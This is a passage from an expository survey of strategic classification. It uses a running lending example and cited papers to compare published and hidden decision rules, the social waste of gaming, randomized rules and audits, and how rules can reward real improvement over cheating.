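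When applicants had few decisions to learn from, hiding the rule led to the rejection of roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the published rule would have accepted. Hiding the rule hurts people with few contacts most. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to simulate what individual users would learn from the people near them. One user would have got a loan with her original features, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been refused, so she changed her features and was refused as a result.

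### Revealing the rule in repeated decisions

A firm that hides its current rule may still have to reveal old ones. Universities, for example, often publish past cutoffs, and applicants use them to guess the next one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges one agent per round and then learns the agent's true label. If it hides its current rule, agents respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it.

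Suppose applicants can submit either of two certificates. A lender has long accepted the first, but discovers that it should accept only the second. If it publishes the change, qualified applicants switch immediately. If it doesn't, they keep submitting the first until the new rule outweighs the old ones in their average. The lender wrongly rejects seven qualified applicants in a row before they switch if γ = 0.9, and 69 if γ = 0.99.

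The general results are bounds on the total number of mistakes in the worst case. They depend on d, the number of mistakes that the best learner would make without gaming, and on two features of the possible moves: k_out, the most points that any agent can reach, and k_in, the most starting points from which agents can reach the same point. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| What agents see | What agents do if they can't get in | Mistakes |
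|---|---|---|
| current rule | stay where they are | k_out × d |
| current rule | may move anyway | k_in × k_out × d |
| past rules only | may move anyway | at most k_in × k_out × d / (1 − γ) |

The first two bounds are the best that a learner without randomness can guarantee. For hidden rules, Shao and colleagues show that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some cases, but they do not show that both can apply in full at once. They also give a cautious algorithm whose mistakes grow only in proportion to the number of candidate rules. This algorithm is better when there are few candidates and agents have long memories.

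Publishing has the clearest advantage when agents remember old rules for a long time and rejected agents don't change their features. Much of that advantage disappears if agents respond only to the most recent rule and rejected agents change their features anyway, because the last two bounds are then about the same. None of the bounds is better when the rule is hidden. But Shao and colleagues assume that some candidate rule makes no mistakes even after agents respond, so gaming does no lasting damage that secrecy could prevent. Their results don't cover cases like the one where raising a score costs 1.25 and every published cutoff performs poorly.

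If the decision-maker hides its rule, it should change the rule rarely. Shao and colleagues' main algorithm for this case waits for repeated mistakes before each update (12 if γ is 0.9) so that agents can catch up. Waiting may not be enough when agents use common learning methods that sometimes try a second-best move. The number of mistakes can then grow without limit, even with only two candidate rules.

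### Combining the two choices

Committing to a published rule suits admissions and lending best, where most applicants are individuals who cannot easily learn a secret rule. A lender that commits can choose a cutoff of 0.7 for accuracy or a lower one to reduce the burden. A lender that wants a lenient cutoff of 0.55, where the burden is only 0.28, also needs to commit, because if it kept retraining it would soon raise the cutoff to 0.6.

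Publishing each rule but continuing to adapt it makes sense when the lender does not know the cost of gaming and sees results quickly. The lender will probably end up with a rule slightly less accurate than the best one, and applicants who prepare long in advance may find that the cutoff has moved.

A fixed secret rule is worth considering only if gaming is so easy that no published rule works well. Even then, the lender is relying on applicants to misjudge the rule in ways that help the lender, and one leak can leave it worse off than if it had published a stricter rule from the start.

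The case for a secret, changing rule is strongest in spam filtering, where the provider can retrain within hours and spammers' wasted effort is no loss to anyone else. Under the same policy, loan applicants would work to meet last year's cutoff and then be judged by this year's.

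## Judging whether the effort is wasted when true quality stays the same

At a cutoff of 0.7, a fifth of the applicants in the running example put effort into raising their scores, but none of them becomes more likely to repay. Whether that effort is wasted depends on what would have happened if nobody could raise a score, and on whose gains and losses count.

### The case that gaming is pure waste

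The Stackelberg cutoff of 0.7 admits exactly the people a cutoff of 0.5 would admit if nobody could change a score, so the lender's accuracy is the same. The only difference is that applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.7 must raise their scores to get loans they would otherwise have got without doing anything. Among 1,000 applicants, they spend a total of 100 times the value of one loan on this. The spending makes no applicant better off and gives the lender no new information.

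When gaming costs differ between groups, the lender can lose as well. Hu and colleagues prove that there are cases where the decision-maker and both groups would all prefer a world in which nobody can change their features. In their example, raising a score costs 3 per unit in group A and 4 in group B. Members of A are qualified from 0.4 upwards and members of B from 0.3. Scores are evenly spread and the groups are the same size. Several cutoffs tie for the fewest mistakes, so the lender picks one that splits the mistakes about evenly between the groups:

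| | Gaming possible | Gaming impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Published cutoff | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Group A wrongly accepted | 9% | 5% |
| Group B wrongly rejected | 9% | 5% |
| Average net gain, group A | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Average net gain, group B | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Subsidising group B's costs leaves both groups worse off than before. It reduces the lender's penalty, but the penalty is still higher than it would be without gaming.

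The result is about averages, and it shows only that such cases exist. Even in this case, members of group A who start between 0.31 and 0.35 prefer the world with gaming, because they get a loan only in that world.

### Spence's reply

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that effort is wasted just because it doesn't change people's true quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. Some workers produce 1 and others 2. Education doesn't change what they produce, but a given amount of it costs the more productive workers half as much.

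Suppose education doesn't make workers more productive, but employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of it and 1 to everyone else. A unit costs the less productive workers 1, so they would have to spend 1.2 for a raise of 1, and they don't. A unit costs the more productive workers 0.5, so they spend 0.6 and get the raise. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart and pay each worker exactly what that worker produces, so they have no reason to change the rule.

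In the running example, too, the better applicants need less effort to reach the cutoff because they start closer to it. But their effort only reveals their original score, which the lender would have seen anyway if nobody had gamed. Two hypothetical lenders make the difference clearer. Each has 100 applicants, half of them qualified, and a loan is worth 1 to every applicant.

The first lender knows nothing about its applicants. It can ask for a certificate that has no bearing on repayment but takes some discipline to get. The effort required is 0.6 for qualified applicants and 1.2 for unqualified ones, so only the qualified will get it.

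The second lender is in the same position as the school with three possible test scores. Its qualified applicants have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, and each extra point costs an applicant 0.6. The lender has to require a score of 2, which costs qualified applicants 0.6 and would cost unqualified ones 1.2.

| | Correct decisions if nobody can spend | Correct decisions with spending | Total spent |
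|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with no information | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| Lender with a score | 100 | 100 | 30 |

On the day of the decision, both lenders see 50 people who have each gone to some trouble and 50 who haven't. For the first lender, the 30 spent produced 50 correct decisions, while for the second it only offset the damage that gaming would have done. Neither lender could tell which case it was in from its rule's current accuracy. It would need to know how well it could do if nobody were able to spend anything, for example from scores it collected before they affected any decisions.

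### Wasted for whom

People who call gaming wasteful may mean that the effort is wasted for the applicant, for the decision-maker or for society, and each claim needs a separate comparison.

For a single applicant, we can judge whether effort is wasted by comparing the applicant's position with and without it, holding the rule fixed. By this test, a rational applicant who knows the rule never wastes effort.

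Because the lender sets its cutoff expecting applicants to game, applicants as a group can still be worse off than if nobody could game and the lender used the best rule for that world. In the running example, the average applicant's net gain without gaming is 0.5. With gaming, it is 1.1 minus the cutoff. Applicants therefore gain if the lender ignores gaming and uses a cutoff of 0.5 (net gain 0.6), break even at the lowest Nash cutoff of 0.6 (net gain 0.5) and lose at the Stackelberg cutoff of 0.7 (net gain 0.4).

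The spending benefits the decision-maker if its best rule is more accurate with the spending than without it. By this measure, the lender with no information gains 50 correct decisions, and the lender in the running example neither gains nor loses. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 increases accuracy from 0.71 to 0.75, but this increase is not a benefit of applicants' effort, because the lower figure is itself a result of gaming.

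The claim about society is the hardest to settle because it depends on how much each correct decision is worth, as well as on who bears the cost. The first lender's applicants spend 0.6 per extra correct decision, which may or may not be worthwhile. In lecture notes on Spence's paper, the MIT economist Autor points out that information may be worth less to society than it costs to convey, even though people have private reasons to convey it.

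In Spence's example, if 70% of workers are the productive kind and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average, 1.7. With signalling, productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.6 on education, which leaves them 1.4, and the others earn 1, so every worker is worse off. Everyone does the same job as before, so total output is unchanged and the education is a pure loss to society, even though it sorts workers perfectly. If employers raised the requirement to 1.9 units of education, they would learn nothing more, but productive workers would spend 0.95 instead of 0.6. Information is worth its cost to society only if someone uses it to do something better, such as lending to people who will repay.

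(Not all spending is lost to society, either. A tutor's fee is the tutor's income, and what society loses is whatever else the tutor could have done with the time.)

### When some people are better at gaming

Spence's sorting works because everyone who finds the signal easy to send is also productive. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let agents differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability. An agent's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, such as the test score they would get without special preparation. Their gaming ability determines how easily they can go beyond it. A high score might then come from a good student or a good gamer. As the stakes rise, actions become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

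The running example shows the effect if half the applicants pay 5 per unit to raise a score and half pay 10, like the two groups earlier, and the lender can't tell them apart. When a loan is worth 1, the best single cutoff is 0.65, with an accuracy of 0.7475. When a loan is worth 2, everyone can raise their score twice as far, so the gap between the two halves doubles too. The best cutoff is then 0.8, which admits applicants with a cost of 5 if their original score is at least 0.4 and those with a cost of 10 only if it is at least 0.6. Accuracy falls to 0.74, and to 0.7275 when a loan is worth 3. If everyone had a cost of 5, the lender could keep its accuracy at 0.75 when the loan's value doubled by raising its cutoff to 0.9.

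Frankel and Kartik show that, as a consequence, existing observers may learn less from people's actions when more observers see them. If landlords began to use credit scores, for example, borrowers would have more reason to work on raising their scores, and banks could learn less from the scores about who will repay.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that a decision-maker should commit to giving data that agents can manipulate less weight than they seem to deserve. In their model, the decision is a matter of degree, like the size of a scholarship, and the decision-maker wants it to match the agent's natural action. The decision-maker sets it by multiplying the agent's score by a weight β and adding a constant. Agents raise their scores in proportion to β and to their gaming ability.

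In their numerical example, natural actions and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally. With the best constant, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people. The second is the error from gaming, and it grows quickly with the weight because a higher weight makes people game more and increases the effect of each bit of gaming.

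| Weight on the score | How the decision-maker might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignores the score | 1 |
| 1 | fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed | 1 |
| 0.68 | keeps refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.318 |
| 0.59 | commits to the best weight | 0.289 |

Ignoring gaming is as bad here as ignoring the data. A decision-maker that refits its rule after each round would go from a weight of 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68. At 0.68, the rule is the best fit to the data it produces, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit to those data, but it also makes people game less, which noticeably improves the data.

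This commitment also helps the people being judged. If their cost of gaming is quadratic, as in one version of the model, their spending is proportional to β², so lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts it by about a quarter. In the running example, by contrast, committing to the most accurate rule meant a higher cutoff and a greater burden. A lender that can only accept or reject can't respond a little less to everyone's score without randomizing.

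Sticking to 0.59 is difficult because, once agents have responded to it, the data would justify a weight of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik add that in a competitive market, a single bank or college that underused its data would fall behind the others. They expect such markets to end up at the less accurate 0.68 unless a government intervenes or the institutions act together.

The advice also assumes that the college has no interest in gaming ability itself. But a college might think that students who are good at preparing for tests will be good at preparing for exams later. In the numerical example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for, the college should give the score more weight than refitting would, not less.

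### Cutting the spending by dropping a feature

A lender that wants to stop applicants from spending money on their scores has several options. Here is how they compare for 1,000 applicants in the running example:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Applicants' spending | What the lender also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.7 | 750 | 100 | a commitment to the cutoff |
| Ignore the score | 500 | 0 | nothing |
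| Random decisions between 0.4 and 0.6 | 747 | 0 | a commitment to decide at random |
| Cutoff of 0.5 with audits | 750 | 0 | about 250 checks, and a penalty |

Dropping the score stops the gaming because applicants have no reason to improve a number that doesn't count. But this lender has no other information, so without the score it can only accept everyone or reject everyone, and it loses 250 correct decisions to save the 100 spent on gaming. The trade is better if other information can replace the score. Suppose the lender also had a record that nobody could fake, and was right 73% of the time using the record alone and 75% of the time using both. Dropping the score would then lose only 20 correct decisions.

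In Frankel and Kartik's model, ignoring the data entirely is never the most accurate choice, because when the data carry very little weight, people hardly game them and they stay almost undistorted. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most for the features that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for instance, could rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using now, if the history is harder to change.

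### Adding noise to the rule

A fixed cutoff encourages gaming because a tiny increase in score can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules that give each score a probability of acceptance. If that probability rises slowly enough with the score, raising a score is never worth the effort.

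In the running example, the lender could accept applicants with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6. Raising a score by 0.01 costs 0.05 and adds 0.05 to the chance of a loan, so nobody gains by it, and a slightly gentler slope would make it a net loss. Each applicant has the same chance of a loan as when the lender drew its cutoff at random between 0.6 and 0.8, so accuracy is again about 74.7%. Under the random cutoff, though, applicants saw the cutoff before they responded and spent effort to reach it, which they no longer do. None of them is worse off on average than under a fixed cutoff of 0.7. For example, someone who starts at 0.5 had to spend effort equal to the full value of a loan to get one under the fixed cutoff, and now has an even chance of getting one with no effort.

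Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified agents spend. In the running example, the best fixed cutoff is 0.65, with an efficiency of 0.696, while the random rule has an efficiency of 0.747. They prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their features, provided that changing to less qualified features is free and that changing features in several steps never costs less than changing them directly. The theorem fails if spending is weighted less than accuracy, since letting some people game may then be worthwhile.

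Randomness can even improve accuracy when gaming is so easy that no cutoff is high enough. If raising a score costs 1.25 per unit, the lender's best cutoff gives an accuracy of 0.66, and applicants spend 0.4 each on average. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.1 to 1 at 0.9, accuracy is about 0.70 and applicants spend nothing.

But the lender will be tempted to abandon the random rule, because once nobody has gamed, it sees everyone's true score and would do better to accept exactly those above 0.5. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. They also note that the law may require the same decision for people with the same features.

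Competition is another problem. Suppose three lenders each use the random rule from the running example and draw independently. Moving from 0.40 to 0.41 still costs an applicant 0.05, but it now raises the chance of getting at least one loan from 0 to 14%. Gaming is worthwhile again, so the lenders would have to coordinate on a gentler slope to prevent it.

Braverman and Garg avoid the temptation to drop the randomness by putting the noise in the feature instead of the decision. In one of their examples, half the people are qualified and have a true signal of 2, and the rest have a signal of 1. Changing a 1 to a 2 costs 0.5. If the decision-maker sees the signals and uses a fixed rule, it can't do better than 50%, because everyone will present a 2. If it sees only a noisy version, in which a 1 looks like a 2 half the time, people with a 1 already have an even chance of acceptance. Making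 acceptance certain isn't worth the 0.5 cost, so they don't change their signal. The decision-maker is then right 75% of the time, and it can't remove the randomness because it never sees the true signals.

Noise can also make a rule fairer. In another example, two groups have the same qualifications but moderately different gaming costs. The most accurate single cutoff makes more mistakes on the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. Adding enough noise to stop all gaming makes accuracy equal for both groups and sometimes raises it overall. These are constructed examples, though, and where a high enough cutoff exists, as in the running example, noise reduces accuracy somewhat.

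### Auditing what applicants report

Some gaming consists of false claims, which a lender can check. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets the decision-maker choose how often to audit each feature that people can fake, and what happens to those it catches. An agent who fakes a feature risks losing the loan and paying a penalty. Faking stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by what the agent loses if caught, is at least as large as the profit from faking.

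Suppose applicants in the running example raise their scores by submitting false documents. The lender wants to keep its cutoff at 0.5, and an applicant just below it could gain almost 1 by faking. If the lender only refuses loans to those it catches, it has to check everyone to deter this applicant. If it also imposes a penalty equal to the value of a loan, an applicant who is caught loses 2 instead of 1, and the lender needs to check only 250 of the 500 people it would accept. Deterring faking saves applicants 100 in spending, so the checks are worthwhile overall if each costs less than 0.4. With a penalty of 4, the lender needs only 100 checks.

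When a feature has a maximum, audits can improve accuracy as well as save money. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider a case where qualified people are already at the top of the scale and everyone else can easily fake their way there. Suppose there are 40 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants, faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2, and getting caught lowers it by 2. No cutoff can separate the two groups, so without audits the lender does best by rejecting everyone, which is right for 60 of the 100 applicants. Auditing 40% of applicants is just enough to stop the faking. If an audit is a tenth as likely to wrongly flag an honest applicant as to catch a faker, the lender is right for about 98 applicants on average.

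Checking less or more than this is worse. With the same cutoff and a detection rate of 30%, everyone unqualified fakes, and the lender is right only about 57 times. At 80%, nobody fakes, but the extra checks flag more honest people, so the lender's correct decisions fall to about 97. If false alarms are common enough and the penalty is harsh enough, qualified people stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore recommend the least auditing that stops the gaming.

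They also prove that the gain from auditing never exceeds the value of the information in the features people can fake. If the scale has no maximum, the lender can raise its cutoff until only qualified people find it worth reaching, much as Spence's employers do, and audits add little accuracy. But this separation requires applicants to spend effort reaching the higher cutoff.

Whether people fake depends only on the product of the detection rate and the loss from getting caught, so a lender can replace checks with harsher penalties. A 40% chance of losing 2 deters as well as an 8% chance of losing 10. Checks cost the lender money, while some of the penalties fall on honest people it wrongly accuses. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a lender that ignores this harm chooses the harshest penalty allowed and as few checks as possible. Someone who counted the harm would check more often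 and punish less.

All of these results come from theory and simulations, and they apply only when someone has reported something false. An audit can expose an invented salary, but it would find nothing false if a family had bought 200 books or a student had raised a score by spending months learning test tricks.

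## Allowing for effort that improves true quality

A student can get higher marks by learning test tricks or by learning the subject. The standard model treats the two alike because it fixes the true label before anyone responds. If the true label can change, a response can be either gaming, which changes only the features, or improvement, which changes the true label as well. The decision-maker then has to consider which kind of effort its rule rewards, as well as whom it accepts.

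### A student who can study or cheat

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model effort separately from features. An agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among several activities. If x_j is the effort spent on activity j, feature i takes the value

F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + … + α_mi x_m)

Here α_ji is how much a unit of activity j contributes to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the activities. It announces a rule that turns features into a score, and the agent divides its effort among the activities to get the highest score. The rule must be monotone: better features never lower the score, and there is always some feature whose increase would raise it. The evaluator decides which activities it wants to encourage.

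Suppose a student has 10 hours to divide between studying and copying answers. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the test mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark and nothing to the test mark. The grade is a weighted average of the two marks.

| Weight on the test | Grade from studying | Grade from copying | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 30 | copies |
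| 20% | 20 | 24 | copies |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | studies |
| 80% | 20 | 6 | studies |

The student studies if the test counts for more than a third of the grade.

Now suppose the student can also cheat on the test, which adds 3 points an hour to the test mark. Studying is now the slower way to raise either mark, so the student wouldn't study if the teacher graded on only one of them. But with equal weights, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. Because studying raises both marks, it is the best choice whenever the weight on the test is between one third and two thirds.

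### When a rule can induce the effort it wants

Whether such weights exist depends on how easily the student can replace studying with something else. To match the effect of one hour of study, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating on the test and 2/3 of an hour of copying homework. That adds up to 1⅓ hours, which is longer than studying. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the student could replace it with 1/3 of an hour of each, saving 20 minutes.

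In the second case, no monotone rule, however complicated, can make the student study. The student could get the same marks by cheating instead of studying, and use the spare time to raise whichever mark still counts.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a linear rule is enough when no swap saves time. They treat finding the quickest replacement for study as a linear programme, a problem of minimising a total subject to linear constraints. Every such problem has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to choose weights on the features that make an hour of study as valuable as possible while no activity is worth more than 1 per hour. If replacing an hour of study takes at least an hour, the dual has a solution in which study is worth exactly 1, and those weights make studying a best choice. With diminishing returns, the weights also depend on the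 budget and the functions f_i, but the existence of suitable weights does not.

So if any monotone rule can induce a pattern of effort, some linear rule can too, and an algorithm can find it quickly. Choosing among several good activities is harder. Suppose a school wants pupils to practise both reading and arithmetic. An hour of practice in either subject adds 3 points to that subject's mark, while an hour spent on multiple-choice tricks adds 2 points to both marks. The school can get pupils to practise only reading by giving the reading mark at least two thirds of the weight, or only arithmetic by giving the arithmetic mark that much. It can't get them to practise both, because half an hour of each adds 1.5 points to each mark, and tricks add the same in only 45 minutes. With many activities, finding the best combination that a rule can induce is NP-hard in general.

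The model assumes that the evaluator knows every α, that all agents are alike, and that agents maximise a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work best when the evaluator only accepts or rejects. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case, with agents who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully know the rule or the causal relationships involved.

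### Why the decision-maker needs to know causes

In the classroom, the teacher knows that studying builds knowledge and copying doesn't. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider cases where it is less obvious which actions lead to real improvement. Suppose a software company notices that good engineers tend to contribute to open-source projects, so it favours applicants who do. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in response will improve. If people contribute because they are already good engineers, those applicants will have more contributions but the same skill. Past data on contributions and skill can look the same in both cases.

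Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the average true label after people respond to it minus the average before. This is a causal quantity because it compares people's true labels with what they would have been if those people hadn't responded.

A decision-maker who wants a rule to improve true quality has to know both what causes the outcome and what people will do to meet the rule. Restricting the rule to features that cause the outcome is not enough. Suppose practice builds skill, and skill helps people get a certificate that does not improve skill. A rule that rewards only the certificate can still raise skill, if practice makes the certificate so much easier to get that people choose to practise.

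Their main theorem says that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Imagine a procedure that takes past data and a cost function, and always either returns a rule that leads to improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Someone who knew that contributions and skill were directly linked, but not which caused which, could use it to find out:

1. Give the procedure the data, with skill as the true label.
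2. Choose costs that let people change their contributions for free and make every other change prohibitively expensive.
3. If contributions cause skill, some rule leads to improvement, so the procedure returns one.
4. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, so the procedure reports failure.

Asking one such question about each link in a network of causes would reveal the links' directions. The proof assumes that some change to each cause would raise its effect on average. Past data alone generally can't reveal these directions, so no procedure can reliably design good incentives from past data and costs alone.

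The theorem is about a procedure that works for every problem. A company that cares about one feature has only one causal question to answer, and it could run an experiment to answer it. Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se", but are meant to show that attempts to reward improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

They make a similar argument about the outcome-monotonic costs in Milli and colleagues' work on social burden. In their causal version of these costs, a change costs something exactly when it raises the true outcome, so writing down such a cost requires already knowing which features affect that outcome. This version describes gaming poorly, because it makes buying books that nobody reads free. Milli and colleagues' original condition avoids this problem because it refers only to the likelihood of a positive outcome associated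 with a person's features in the data.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects to sorting features into causal and non-causal ones. The same observed feature can change in either way. A test mark, for example, can rise through study or through tricks. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model handles this because it applies the distinction to activities instead of features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) keeps the sorting, adds a category of unobserved variables, and trains classifiers to anticipate changes in both features and true labels.

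### Learning causes from how people respond

A decision-maker that keeps changing its rule is already running something like an experiment. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that people's responses can reveal which features affect true quality.

In their example, a student's high school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict success at university in old data. Suppose only grades matter, but the two were so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects. The university's first formula gives the two equal weight. Renting a fancy car is easier than getting better grades, so applicants rent cars. Two students with the same grades may now arrive in very different cars and do equally well at university. When the university refits its formula to the new data, the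 weight on cars drops and the weight on grades rises, so the next applicants have more reason to work on their grades.

In the formal model, the true outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Each agent has a budget and spends it on the one feature that raises its predicted score most. The learner refits its formula by least squares after each batch of agents. With a suitable batch size, the error in the estimated weights shrinks as one over the square root of the number of agents, so halving the error takes about four times as many agents.

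The learner finds out only about features that people change, so ordinary refitting can get stuck. Suppose two features matter, the second twice as much as the first, but the initial formula favours the first. Everyone works on the first, so the data don't show the second's effect, and a common convention for choosing among equally good fits sets its weight to zero. Nobody then has a reason to work on the second feature. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by choosing, among the formulas that fit the past data equally well, one that puts a large weight on an untested feature. Some agents will then spend their effort on features that turn out not to matter.

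The method works only if people make real changes. If students raised their grades by cheating, the university would see higher grades without greater success and might conclude that grades don't matter. The learner also has to observe the true outcome of every agent, including applicants the university would reject. The result is compatible with Miller and colleagues' theorem because the learner gets its causal knowledge by changing the rule and observing the outcomes.

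### Linear rules with improvement inside the model

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, remove the need to sort features by making the strong assumption that anyone who changes their features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who had those features originally. They also assume that this likelihood rises with a weighted sum of the features, and that raising each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit.

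In the running example, an applicant who raises their score from 0.5 to 0.7 would then become 70% likely to repay. The lender's accuracy is two percentage points higher at each cutoff than with pure gaming:

| Published cutoff | Accuracy if effort is gaming | Accuracy if effort is improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The best cutoff is still 0.7. Shrivastava and colleagues prove more generally that the best rule for pure gaming does at least as well under improvement as the best rule for a world without any response. The running example shows why, if we compare cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7 for each applicant:

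- Applicants who start below 0.3 don't respond to either cutoff, and both reject them.
- Those who start between 0.3 and 0.5 would rise to 0.5 under the lower cutoff, and accepting them would be right half the time. The higher cutoff rejects them at their original scores, which is right more than half the time.
- Those who start at 0.5 or above get in under both cutoffs, and some of them improve more under the higher one.

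So a lender that doesn't know how effort affects repayment can safely prefer the Stackelberg cutoff to the unadjusted one, at least if it cares only about accuracy and the assumptions hold. (Shrivastava and colleagues also state that with one feature, the best cutoff under improvement lies between those two. The upper limit can fail slightly. If the chance of repaying were x² instead of x, the Stackelberg cutoff would be about 0.907 and the best cutoff under improvement about 0.921.)

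They prove that the number of examples needed to learn a good rule grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, if the learner knows how the chance of being qualified depends on those features. If the learner has to estimate this relationship, the estimation error adds to the rule's error. On American census data about income, their method made the wrong decision 6.4% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that accounts only for gaming and 40.6% for an ordinary classifier. On an older census dataset, the gaming-only method did slightly better, with an error rate of 15.5% against 15.8% for theirs.

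These experiments can't test the main assumption, because they drew people's new labels from an estimated model that already contained it. The assumption clearly fails for the book example, where it implies that a child whose parents just bought 100 books has the same prospects as one who grew up with them.

### Promotion ladders

When there is one test with a single mark, an agent takes the easiest way to reach the cutoff, so if cheating is easier than learning, no cutoff will lead anyone to learn. Kleinberg and Raghavan address this by adding a second feature. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, instead use the fact that learning lasts while cheating has to be repeated each time.

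In their model, an agent takes repeated tests. After each test it moves up a level, stays where it is or moves down, and higher levels bring larger rewards. The agent keeps a share γ of its skill from one period to the next and values next period's costs and rewards at a fraction β of today's. Suppose learning costs 5 per mark and cheating costs 2, with γ = 0.8 and β = 0.9. A mark gained by learning saves the agent from learning 0.8 of a mark next time, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.60 today. The long-run cost of learning is therefore 5 − 3.60 = 1.40 per mark, less than the 2 for cheating.

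In general, the agent never chooses to learn if (1 − βγ) times the cost of learning is more than the cost of cheating. If the agent forgot half of what it learned each period, the long-run cost of learning in this example would be 2.75, and no series of cutoffs could make learning worthwhile.

Even when learning can be worthwhile for agents, whether they learn depends on the cutoffs. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level further boosts an agent's skill, for instance because teachers give more attention to students who did well on the last exam. With two levels, a very low cutoff can lead agents to cheat at least part of the way, because they can rely on this boost to make up for what they forget. With a very high cutoff, maintaining the skill takes too much effort, and agents either cheat or give up. With a cutoff between these extremes, agents who start close enough to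 it learn, though when it is near the upper end of this middle range, those who start further away cheat. The main result is that, under conditions the researchers call mild, a suitable series of rising cutoffs can bring an agent to an arbitrarily high level entirely through honest effort.

This works only if the designer knows the agent's costs, memory and patience, and the agent plans over an unlimited future. A ladder designed for people who remember 80% of what they learn could lead someone who remembers half to cheat all the way up.

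*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies less far-sighted agents. Promotion now depends partly on chance, and a test may make no decision when the result is uncertain. The paper compares an agent who never cheats with one who never learns. Both otherwise choose whatever gives them the highest payoff in the current period. If the cutoffs rise in small steps that satisfy the paper's conditions, the honest agent earns more in the long run, even though learning takes more effort per mark. But an agent who looked only at the current period and was free to choose would still cheat, because cheating takes less effort in that period. The result gives people a reason to adopt honesty as a lasting policy but doesn't explain how short-sighted people would come to do so.

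### Whether improvement justifies the burden

Milli and colleagues concede that the burden on qualified people may be acceptable if a rule leads unqualified people to improve. The strength of this argument for a strict cutoff depends on how much extra improvement the strictness brings.

In the running example, improvement is a reason to have a rule that people can work towards, but not a reason to prefer a cutoff of 0.7 to one of 0.5. If all effort is improvement, 20 more of every 1,000 applicants become able to repay under either cutoff, because in both cases a fifth of applicants raise their scores by an average of 0.1. But the burden on those who were qualified from the start is nearly three times as high at 0.7.

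Hu and colleagues point out that even when a feature seems to reflect individual effort, people who can change it more easily have an advantage, because responding to a rule takes money and information that some people have less of. Their model keeps the true label fixed, but the same problem arises when effort improves true quality. If raising a score costs group B 10 per unit instead of group A's 5, half as many of its members respond, and they improve half as much on average. For every 1,000 members of each group, 20 people in group A become able to repay, but only 5 in group B. The two groups started out equally qualified but no longer are, and a lender that looked only at repayment would find that its rule was working well.

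To tell whether applicants are gaming or improving, a lender needs both their original scores and the repayment rate of those who raise their scores. In the running example with a cutoff of 0.7, these applicants will repay 60% of the time if they are gaming and 70% if they are fully improving. The repayment rate alone isn't enough, because a rate of 65% could mean that their scores rose by twice as much as their chance of repaying. It could also mean pure gaming by people with a cost of 10 per unit, who start between 0.6 and 0.7.

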